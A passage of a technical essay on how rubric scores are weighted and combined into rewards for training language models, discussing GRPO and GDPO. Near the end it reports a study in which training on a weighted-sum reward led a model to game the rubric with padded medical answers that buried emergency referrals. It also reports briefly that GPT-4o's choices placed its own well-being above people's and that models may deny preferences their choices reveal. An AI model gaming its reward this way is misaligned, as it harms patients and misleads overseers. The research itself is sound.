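B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. It equals the average gain times how many more criteria i satisfies than j, divided by K. G is the effect of unequal gains. It equals the sum of each gain minus the average gain over the criteria that only i satisfies, minus the same sum over those that only j satisfies, all divided by K. E is the remaining noise, from differences between individual scores and the judge's averages for satisfied and unsatisfied responses.

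For example, suppose a rubric has three criteria with gains of 9, 9 and 36, which average 18. Response i satisfies the first two and response j only the third. Then B = 18 × 1/3 = 6. The gains for i's criteria are each 9 below the average and the gain for j's is 18 above it, so G = (−9 − 9 − 18)/3 = −12. Without noise, the difference is B + G = −6, so j wins by 6 points despite satisfying fewer criteria.

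Fan and colleagues checked how often the raw scores ranked the response that met more criteria first. They also used RubricHub-6, a dataset they built with 16 criteria per prompt and labels from a model-based review.

| Pairs in the correct order (%) | Imbalance helps (G > 0) | Imbalance hurts (G < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00 | 86.44 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24 | 75.71 |
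| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08 | 94.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26 | 89.90 |

Equalizing the gains, the obvious repair, lowered accuracy. Using the true labels, the researchers shifted and rescaled each criterion's scores so that unsatisfied responses averaged 0 and satisfied ones averaged 1. This makes G zero, but the share of candidate groups with no ranking errors fell from 75.30% to 70.26% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 21.95% for Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6.

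Rescaling a criterion's scores by its gain also divides their noise by that gain. Suppose scores typically stray by 6 points on every criterion. After rescaling, that noise is 6/36, or about 0.17, on a criterion with a gain of 36, but 6/9, or about 0.67, on one with a gain of 9. A low gain can mean that the judge barely distinguishes satisfied responses from unsatisfied ones. The raw sum gives such a criterion little influence, and rescaling removes that protection against noise. Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores to a range they compute from the current group of candidates.

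Their correct order ranks responses by the number of criteria each one satisfies. This ranking already assumes that all the criteria matter equally, so satisfying one makes up for failing any other. The errors in the table are therefore differences from that count. Someone who cares most about the criterion with the gain of 36 might well prefer response j.

Declared weights don't reliably fix this. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1, and in another experiment Fan and colleagues treated the ranking by official weighted total as correct. Even though those weights determined the correct ranking, applying them to the judge's scores produced fewer fully correct groups than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. The weight multiplies the gain, so a hard criterion with a gain of 9 has an influence of 27, still less than the 36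 of a soft criterion with a gain of 36.

### What a weight has to mean

In multi-criteria decision analysis, a weight is a scaling constant that depends on the range the scale covers. *The benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* gives an example in which a 0-to-10 scale covers prices from $4,000 to $6,000. The weight on price then expresses the value of saving $2,000. If the range doubled to $4,000, the weight would have to double too, assuming that each dollar is worth the same. "How important is price?" therefore has no definite answer unless the question specifies the changes being compared, as in "Is saving $2,000 worth more to you than this improvement in comfort?"

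Swing weighting uses questions of the second kind. A doctor first imagines a response with the lower of the two scores on each criterion, 6 on accuracy and 4 on kindness. The doctor then chooses whether to raise accuracy to 9 or kindness to 6. Suppose the doctor picks accuracy, gives that improvement 100 points, and gives the kindness improvement 80. Response A has the accuracy improvement and B has the kindness improvement, so A wins.

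Dividing by the size of each improvement gives 100/3, or about 33, per point of accuracy and 80/2, or 40, per point of kindness. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are about 0.45 and 0.55. Kindness gets the larger weight even though the doctor values the accuracy improvement more, because the kindness improvement is two points and the accuracy improvement is three.

The method also works when the kindness scores are doubled. The improvement then runs from 8 to 12 but is still worth 80, so each point counts for 20 and A still wins by the same margin.

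Alternatively, the doctor can look for two responses that seem equally good. With the values above, A could drop to 8.4 on accuracy before the two seemed equally good. A gain of 2.4 points of accuracy would make up for a loss of 2 points of kindness, an exchange rate of 1.2 points of accuracy per point of kindness. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, describes this kind of direct tradeoff.

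Rescaling every criterion to run from 0 to 1 and adding the scores with equal weights still sets an exchange rate, because it makes going from worst to best on accuracy worth as much as going from worst to best on kindness. That rate changes whenever a new worst or best response shifts the endpoints. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which studies language models' decisions, also fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, but on a single utility scale. There the convention separates the spread of the utilities from how sharply the model responds to them.

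In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot compare the problem to measuring length. We can measure a rod by laying copies of a standard rod end to end and counting them, but we can't combine kind responses this way. Conjoint measurement, a theory from the early 1960s, uses a second criterion as the standard instead. For example, we can find the gain in accuracy that exactly offsets the step from 4 to 5 in kindness, then the next gain in accuracy that offsets the same step, and so on. These gains all have the same value, even if they cover different numbers of points. The unit comes from tradeoffs between criteria, which single-criterion comparisons leave out.

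### When no set of weights works

This procedure assumes that the value of a step in accuracy doesn't depend on the rest of the response. The general condition is called mutual preferential independence, and it requires that tradeoffs among any of the criteria not depend on the levels of the others. For example, if brevity were a third criterion, a doctor who accepts 2.4 points of accuracy for 2 of kindness in a short reply would have to accept the same trade in a long one. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* links this condition to an additive function, which values each criterion separately and adds up the values.

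Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer for whom the value of extra space depends on the price. If the house is cheap, the buyer has money left to throw parties, so extra space is valuable. If it is expensive, extra space just means more cleaning. A fixed number of points for space therefore can't represent both situations.

With only two criteria, there is no third one to vary, so the condition needs a different test, such as double cancellation. Suppose someone ranks nine responses, which combine three levels of accuracy with three levels of kindness, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

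| | Low kindness | Medium kindness | High kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium accuracy | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High accuracy | 4 | 8 | 9 |

More accuracy is always better here, and so is more kindness. Suppose the ranking came from an additive score f(accuracy) + g(kindness), where f and g can be any functions. Medium accuracy with low kindness (3) beats low accuracy with medium kindness (2), so

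f(medium) + g(low) > f(low) + g(medium).

High accuracy with medium kindness (8) beats medium accuracy with high kindness (7), so

f(high) + g(medium) > f(medium) + g(high).

Adding the two lines and canceling f(medium) and g(medium) from both sides leaves

f(high) + g(low) > f(low) + g(high).

High accuracy with low kindness should therefore beat low accuracy with high kindness, but the table ranks them 4 and 6, in the opposite order. No weights can reproduce this ranking, even if the developers also stretch or compress the scales.

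The ranking isn't irrational. Someone may think that accurate information does little good when the delivery is cruel, so accuracy matters less in the low-kindness column. Developers could run the same test on a reward model's overall verdicts before estimating any weights. A single failure that persists when they repeat the comparisons rules out an additive score, though passing once doesn't prove that one exists. Morton describes a related test, the Reidemeister condition, which uses pairs that seem equally good. Under some technical assumptions, an additive score exists if and only if this condition holds everywhere.

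*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) extends an example with two criteria and three levels, as in the table, to larger sets. It shows that for some preferences under which improvements never hurt, every additive model ranks at least a fixed share of all pairs wrong, however many levels the criteria have. This holds even if the model can transform each criterion and the total.

### How peer reviewers combine criteria

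Kitch and Shah also analyzed how people combine criteria in practice, using 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers mark each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and give it an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. Kitch and Shah estimated the overall rating from the three marks, assuming only that a higher mark never lowers that rating.

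One more point on a criterion raised the estimated rating by about 0.4 when the other two marks were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. The researchers also fitted models ranging from a pure weighted sum to the fully flexible version. On reviews set aside for testing, the most flexible model did best and the weighted sum did worst.

This is good evidence against a weighted sum, but it doesn't show that the exchange rate changes. If a point of soundness and a point of contribution both become three times as valuable on strong papers, the rate between them stays the same. Applying an upward-curving transformation to a weighted sum could produce that pattern without changing how the sum ranks papers. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain why with a simple case: ranking options by a product of positive scores is the same as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms.

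The distinction matters for reward models because training usually maximizes average reward, which depends on the sizes of the differences as well as their order. An additive ranking doesn't guarantee that the sizes are right. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that some decision analysis papers justify an additive function by preferential independence without mentioning the assumptions about strength of preference. The peer-review data are also limited because reviewers give the marks and the overall rating in the same form, so some may adjust the marks to fit a verdict they have already reached.

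The pattern also differs between settings, so a developer can't safely copy it from one task to another. In Kitch and Shah's analysis of Tripadvisor hotel reviews, with the other ratings at 3 stars, improving service from 1 star to 2 raised the overall rating considerably, while going from 4 to 5 did almost nothing. For papers, by contrast, a good mark adds more when the others are good too.

Language models combine criteria differently from people. Kitch and Shah estimated how human reviewers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B combined three criterion marks into an overall score when reviewing ICLR 2024 papers. For the same three marks, GPT-4o's function differed from the human one by a mean squared error of 0.97 on the 1-to-10 scale, and Llama's by 5.16. These differences would have remained even if the models had agreed with people on every criterion.

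### Measuring the rate

To find an exchange rate, researchers need overall choices between responses that conflict. Suppose people choose between A and B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(a × 3 − k × 2),

where a is the effect of one point of accuracy, k is the effect of one point of kindness, and 3 and 2 are the score gaps. Noise shrinks a and k by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio k/a, which is the exchange rate. If people split evenly, 3a = 2k and the rate is 1.5. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) states the general rule: multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same number changes no choice probability. To learn whether the rate is constant, researchers would need conflicts at several levels of accuracy and kindness.

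They can also give the model the size of some differences directly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that known margins in reward units can fix the scale, as long as adjusting the rewards of individual responses can't cancel them all out. Money can supply such a unit. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better of two responses and collected more than 25,000 answers. Giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. The improvement was worth 6.34 in a pair where the worse response was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 in a pair where both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative.

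A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. That isn't surprising, since only the first model had seen amounts of money. The annotators also never had to pay. But if annotators valued improvements in accuracy and kindness in this way, the amounts would put both on the same scale.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used language models' choices to estimate their exchange rates, or how many units of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices placed a higher value on its own well-being than on that of many people, including the average middle-class American. The paper notes that a model may deny favoring one country's population over another when asked directly, even though its choices show that preference.

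*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features such as a view. It repeated the test with prices in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars, which shouldn't affect what a view is worth. After conversion back to Hong Kong dollars, the values were broadly similar, although some models' values for some features became more extreme.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to the prognosis example. A friend asks how their cake tasted, and the model must choose the speaker's reply, such as "not amazing", given the speaker's true opinion, such as one star out of five. The researchers explain the choices by a weighted sum of how informative the reply is, how good it makes the friend feel, and how the speaker wants to come across. Instructing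 the models to be informative or kind shifted these weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same goals shift them in people.

The comparison with people has the same unit problem. Murthy and colleagues measure the social value of a reply by the number of stars the friend would infer from it, on a scale of 1 to 5. The human study used 0 to 3 hearts, so a weight of the same size doesn't mean quite the same thing for models and people.

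Other measures rank values without giving an exchange rate between them. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) counts how often a model favors one value over another in everyday dilemmas. A value could be favored 80% of the time because the model gives it a high weight, or because the dilemmas usually put more of it at stake.

A measured exchange rate may also fail to carry over to new situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how language models weigh their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The weights estimated from 15 standard preference tests didn't consistently predict what the models did in three games where these goals conflicted. But behavioral models fitted to one game did retain some predictive power in the others.

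*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that even how the options are presented changes language models' preferences. Developers who want to know a judge's exchange rate would therefore need to measure it with the same prompt format and kind of responses they use in training.

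## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

Developers usually combine criterion scores by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. The criteria then trade off at the same rates for every response, whatever its strengths and weaknesses.

### Every failure has a price

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In one version, a language-model judge checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is

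r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if response y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a named pitfall counts for 0.9.

Failing an essential criterion therefore lowers the score by exactly as much as failing an important one and an optional one together. One of the rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. Recommending the safe dose is essential, showing the steps of the calculation is important, and interpreting one of the laboratory values is optional. A response that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3,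 or about 0.81. A response that gives the safe dose and omits only the calculation steps and the laboratory interpretation gets the same score.

Decision analysts call a weighted sum a compensatory rule. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that such a rule lets a high score on one dimension hide a critical violation on another. A veto would prevent this, but so would a large enough weight. If the safe-dose criterion had a weight above 4.3, it would outweigh the other six criteria combined.

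Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score. This did better overall than the explicit sum, which they describe as easier to control but sometimes brittle. The importance labels made little difference in a separate test on 1,000 medical conversations, where the trained model scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without.

The averaging over contexts by Pitis and colleagues uses the same arithmetic:

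u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) u((x, z), y),

where p(z | x) is the probability of context z given prompt x, and u((x, z), y) is the score of response y in that context. Suppose the patient from the earlier example wants accuracy with probability 0.45 and kindness with probability 0.55. Response A gets 0.45 × 9 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.25, and Response B gets 6. These probabilities fix the exchange rate at 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2 points of accuracy per point of kindness.

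An ordinary reward model can handle the same uncertainty differently. Suppose each annotator guesses the context and then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. A wins with probability 0.45 × σ(3) + 0.55 × σ(−2), or about 49%, so a reward model trained on these choices ranks B first. Pitis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the standard approach amounts to the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. A's 3-point lead on accuracy counts for little more than B's 2-point lead under this rule, because either lead wins most of the time.

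The averaging formula can rank two responses wrongly if its probabilities are inaccurate. Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in the score gap between two responses is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the average error in the gaps for each context, weighted by the true probabilities. The second is the error in each context's probability times the size of the estimated gap in that context, summed over all contexts. In the example, an error of 0.1 in both probabilities can change the overall gap by 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, which is enough to turn A's lead of 0.25 into a lead of 0.25 for B.

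### A response that no weights select

A third response, M, scores 7 on accuracy and 5 on kindness. It gives more of the survival figures than B and puts them more gently than A. Neither A nor B dominates it. With weight w on accuracy, M totals 5 + 2w, compared with 4 + 5w for A and 6 for B.

M beats A only if w is below 1/3, and beats B only if w is above 1/2. No weight satisfies both conditions, so M never wins.

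A graph of kindness against accuracy shows why. Responses with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The winner is the last response this line touches as it moves toward higher totals. M lies just below the line from A to B, which passes through a kindness of 5⅓ where accuracy is 7, so the moving line always passes M before it reaches at least one of A and B. Changing the units, for example by doubling every kindness score, doesn't help, because M stays below the line from A to B.

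This matters most when a system generates several responses and sends the user the highest-scoring one. It doesn't matter when one response is best on every criterion. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which presents a method for improving the software around an AI agent, comes close to this case. On one benchmark, it reports only two undominated candidates in the early rounds and a single candidate that was best on both objectives in the last round.

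Randomizing between responses can also remove the problem. If a system sends A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, average accuracy is 7 and average kindness is 5⅓, so the mixture does better than M. A language model already samples its responses at random, and training adjusts their probabilities, so the choice is between policies, meaning rules that assign probabilities to responses. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that weighted sums can find every undominated policy if policies may randomize, and give a counterexample for policies that can't. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in the problems it studies, an optimal policy for K objectives needs to mix at most K policies that don't randomize.

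But the weights don't determine which mixture to use. At w = 0.4, A, B and every mixture of them have the same total. The best policy always sends A if w is slightly higher and B if it is slightly lower. Qiu and colleagues describe weighted sums as less controllable for this kind of reason. The averages also don't show that, under the mixture, a third of patients get the bluntest response and the rest get the vaguest. A doctor who wants every patient to get a balanced answer would still prefer M.

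### Scores that can choose the compromise

A nonlinear score can select M without randomizing. One option is the Tchebycheff score. For each criterion, subtract the response's score from the best available score and multiply the difference by a weight. The larger of the two results is the response's Tchebycheff score, and the response with the lowest Tchebycheff score is selected. Here the best available scores are 9 on accuracy and 6 on kindness.

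| | Accuracy shortfall | Kindness shortfall | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Response B | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Response M | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

M wins whenever the weight on accuracy is between 1/4 and 1/2. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the weights in such a score can reach every undominated policy, even without randomizing.

Because this score counts only the worst shortfall, the direction of training can change abruptly when a different criterion becomes the worst. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) reports that fixed scores of this kind often make training unstable. Its method for robots uses a smoothed version that becomes sharper when the objectives agree and smoother when they conflict.

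Some nonlinear scores also fail to rank M first. Multiplying accuracy by kindness gives 36 for A, 36 for B and 35 for M. Raising accuracy to a power before multiplying doesn't put M first either, because M beats A only if the power is below about 0.89 and beats B only if it is above about 1.18. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper, notes the same limit for its product of two objectives.

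*Projection Optimization* (2025) develops RLHF methods for a family of scores that includes the weighted sum:

(w × accuracyᵖ + (1 − w) × kindnessᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. At p = −1, it is the weighted harmonic mean, which with w = 0.6 gives 6.00 for A and B and 6.03 for M. Lower values of p penalize imbalance more heavily. When p is below 1, the exchange rate depends on the scores, because losing a point of kindness lowers the combined score more when kindness is already low.

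The best policy can also depend on whether developers apply a nonlinear rule to each response or to the average scores. Suppose the rule is to maximize the lower of the two scores. Response C scores 4 on accuracy and 9 on kindness, and a policy that sends A or C with equal probability averages 6.5 on both criteria. If the rule applies to averages, this policy beats always sending B, by 6.5 to 6. If it applies to each response, A and C both get 4, so the policy averages 4 and loses to B's 6.

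No reward for individual responses can reproduce the ranking based on averages, because the mixture's expected reward must lie between the rewards of A and C, and that ranking puts the mixture above both. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a rule ranks all policies by their expected total rewards on several objectives, a single reward for each action in each state can reproduce the whole ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. But if the developer only needs one particular policy to come first, and that policy doesn't randomize or depend on the past, some reward will rank it first.

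### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi wanted to combine the preferences of different people, but the theorem can also apply to the competing interests of one person, as Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. The theorem assumes that each interest, and the overall judgment, ranks gambles by expected utility. It also assumes Pareto indifference, meaning that two gambles rank equally overall if they rank equally for every interest. The overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.

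The theorem implies that M can't be better than both A and B if the scores are utilities in this sense and kindness never counts against a response. A gamble is then as good for kindness as its average kindness score, and likewise for accuracy. Consider a response N that scores 7 on accuracy and 5⅓ on kindness. On each criterion, N is as good as a gamble with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B, so by Pareto indifference the two are equally good overall. The gamble's overall expected utility lies between the utilities of A and B, so N can't be better than both. M can't be either, because it is as accurate as N and less kind.

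Someone who prefers M can reply that the scores aren't utilities. If a guaranteed 5 on kindness is better than an even chance of 4 or 6, the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than the step from 5 to 6. On a corrected scale, M may lie above the line between A and B, and a weighted sum could select it. Bradley-Terry scores come from choices between definite responses, so the data don't show that they measure the value of gambles. Pitis notes that a curved transformation preserves every ranking of definite outcomes but changes whether the numbers work as expected utilities.

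The other reply is to reject Pareto indifference, one of Harsanyi's assumptions. A doctor may think that reliably balancing truth and gentleness is valuable in itself, so that a gamble between a blunt response and a vague one is worse than N, even though the two are equally good on each criterion. I find no flaw in that preference.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the economist Amartya Sen criticized Harsanyi's results as hardly relevant to social ethics. One of Sen's main objections was that the weights depend on how the separate utilities are scaled, which is the unit problem again. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds conditions that make the weights equal. It also notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later proofs avoid.

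Harsanyi's theorem still holds approximately when its assumptions are slightly violated. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the Pareto conditions fail by at most a given amount, the overall utility differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that AI alignment researchers often cite Harsanyi to justify adding up preferences, but argues that other rules may work better in practice, even for people who accept the theorem as an ideal.

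Adding values can also go wrong when an agent discounts them at different rates. Pitis describes an agent that values both work and play but discounts future play much more steeply. Adding the two values gives 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow, and 1.00 for always playing. The agent therefore plays today, but it faces the same choice every day, so it always plays and ends up with the worst of the three plans. Avoiding this requires a reward that depends on what the agent has already done.

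A more practical argument for weighted sums is that people can inspect them. Anyone can read the weights in the bicarbonate rubric, see that a missing dose is penalized as much as two lesser omissions, and object. This is much harder when a judge merges the criteria internally. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) predicts separate scores for different goals and then adds them into one reward, partly because this is easier to interpret.

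### What training does to the sum

Visible weights are useful only if training follows them. Many developers now train language models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and each response gets a total reward r. GRPO then computes its advantage,

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage generally means a stronger push.

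*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that normalizing the total of several rewards can erase the difference between earning one reward and earning two. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first response earns neither. If the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If it earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so training reinforces a response that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns only one.

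Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ,

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.

It then normalizes A across the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Before that last step, the example works out as follows.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
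|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to continuous rewards in *BalCapRLa*, an Apple paper on image captions. They prove that if the other responses in the group stay the same, GRPO gives a response the same advantage for any combination of rewards with the same total. A response that scores 9 on accuracy and 4 on kindness therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores 7 and 6. But this follows from adding the scores. If the weights are right, the two responses are equally good, and a method that ranks one above the other is using different weights.

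GDPO in effect uses different weights. In a group containing only A and B, equal-weight GRPO favors A, which totals 13 to B's 12. GDPO gives A +0.71 for accuracy and −0.71 for kindness, and gives B the reverse, so both total zero. This makes the 3-point accuracy gap count the same as the 2-point kindness gap, and that exchange rate depends on which responses are in the group.

GDPO doesn't preserve every conflict either. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each response's total is 1, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. By their formula, the separate advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, but these cancel exactly when the rewards have equal weights.

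### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must call the right software functions in the right format. Averaged over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO's formula also makes reward totals of 0 and 2 produce a stronger training signal than totals of 0 and 1, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never learned the format.

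On mathematics problems, models earned rewards for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A 1.5-billion-parameter model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the GDPO model got 29.4% right and the GRPO model 23.1%. The original model got 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the token limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate in several comparisons using larger models.

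In a later test, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between GRPO and GDPO across four sizes of coding model trained with seven rewards. Average accuracy with the two methods was within 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. The paper proposes keeping GRPO's total but changing its divisor, so that rewards with large numerical ranges don't dominate the normalization. Every response in a group has the same divisor, so this changes the strength of the training signal but not which response ranks first. The proposed method had the highest average accuracy at all four sizes.

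### Training separate policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still compete within each update. Its method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns from responses that fail on at least one reward. The policies share one language model and differ in a learned prefix. To choose each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for it and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's score. Developers can change the weights after training.

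Liang and colleagues measured how often models' answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were both correct and properly formatted. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model met both criteria 28.4% of the time with PRISM and 8.7% with GDPO. Most of the gain came from formatting, since accuracy alone rose only from 28.4% to 33.0%. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the combined figures were much closer, at 28.6% and 26.8%.

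Mixing policies still relies on weighted sums. In the derivation by Liang and colleagues, each ideal policy multiplies a response's original probability by an exponential of its reward. Multiplying these policies adds their rewards in the exponent. Without the negative policy, the result is the policy that training on the weighted sum would ideally produce. If A, B and M started out equally likely, no positive weights would make M the most likely response. The negative policy adds the only nonlinear term, which penalizes responses that do badly on any one reward.

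### When a larger weight doesn't create a priority

Liu and colleagues also tested whether developers can use weights to put correctness ahead of brevity. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, the first two reductions hardly changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, but the reduction to 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers' explanation is that brevity is much easier to improve than correctness. Models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 steps, at first at the expense of correctness.

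Another possible reason is that GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies, so halving its weight halves both quantities and leaves the advantages unchanged. On problems the model can't yet solve, the push toward short answers would then be equally strong at any positive weight.

Making the length reward conditional on the answer being correct worked better.

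| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Correct (%) | Over the length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the conditional reward and equal weights, a wrong answer gets 0 at any length, a long correct answer gets 1 and a short correct answer gets 2. No weighted sum of correctness and brevity gives this ranking. Brevity would need a weight of zero for short and long wrong answers to tie, and a positive weight for short correct answers to beat long ones.

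The effect of changing the weights also became more predictable. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditional length reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of answers over the length limit rose steadily with both GRPO and GDPO.

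## Thresholds, vetoes and outranking

Under the conditional length reward, a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. An ordinary weighted sum lets a response offset any failure with gains on other criteria, and training tends to favor whichever gains are easiest to make.

### How training exploits a weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening with medical advice. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. Training raised the model's coverage, which is its score on the detailed criteria that HealthBench supplies for each conversation, from 26.6 to 32.1. But it cut the model's appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is scored on criteria that practicing clinicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

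When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long answer. Two language-model judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in about 66% and 94% of pairs.

The weighted sum rewarded this behavior before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. Each criterion carries a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to satisfy, so a reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about emergency care.

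The paper's remedy, ProRubric, groups criteria that must hold together. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where to send the patient. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = Σₖ Wₖ × (product of qᵢ over group k) / Σₖ Wₖ,

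where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k. One failure makes the product zero, so the whole group earns nothing. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that voids it whatever else the response contains.

Suppose three equally weighted criteria form a group with a third of the total weight. In a weighted sum, satisfying one of them always adds a ninth of the maximum reward. With grouping, it adds a third if the other two are also satisfied, and nothing otherwise. If the model satisfies each of those two 20% of the time, independently, the average gain is 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.013. If it satisfies each 90% of the time, the average gain is 0.27.

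| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
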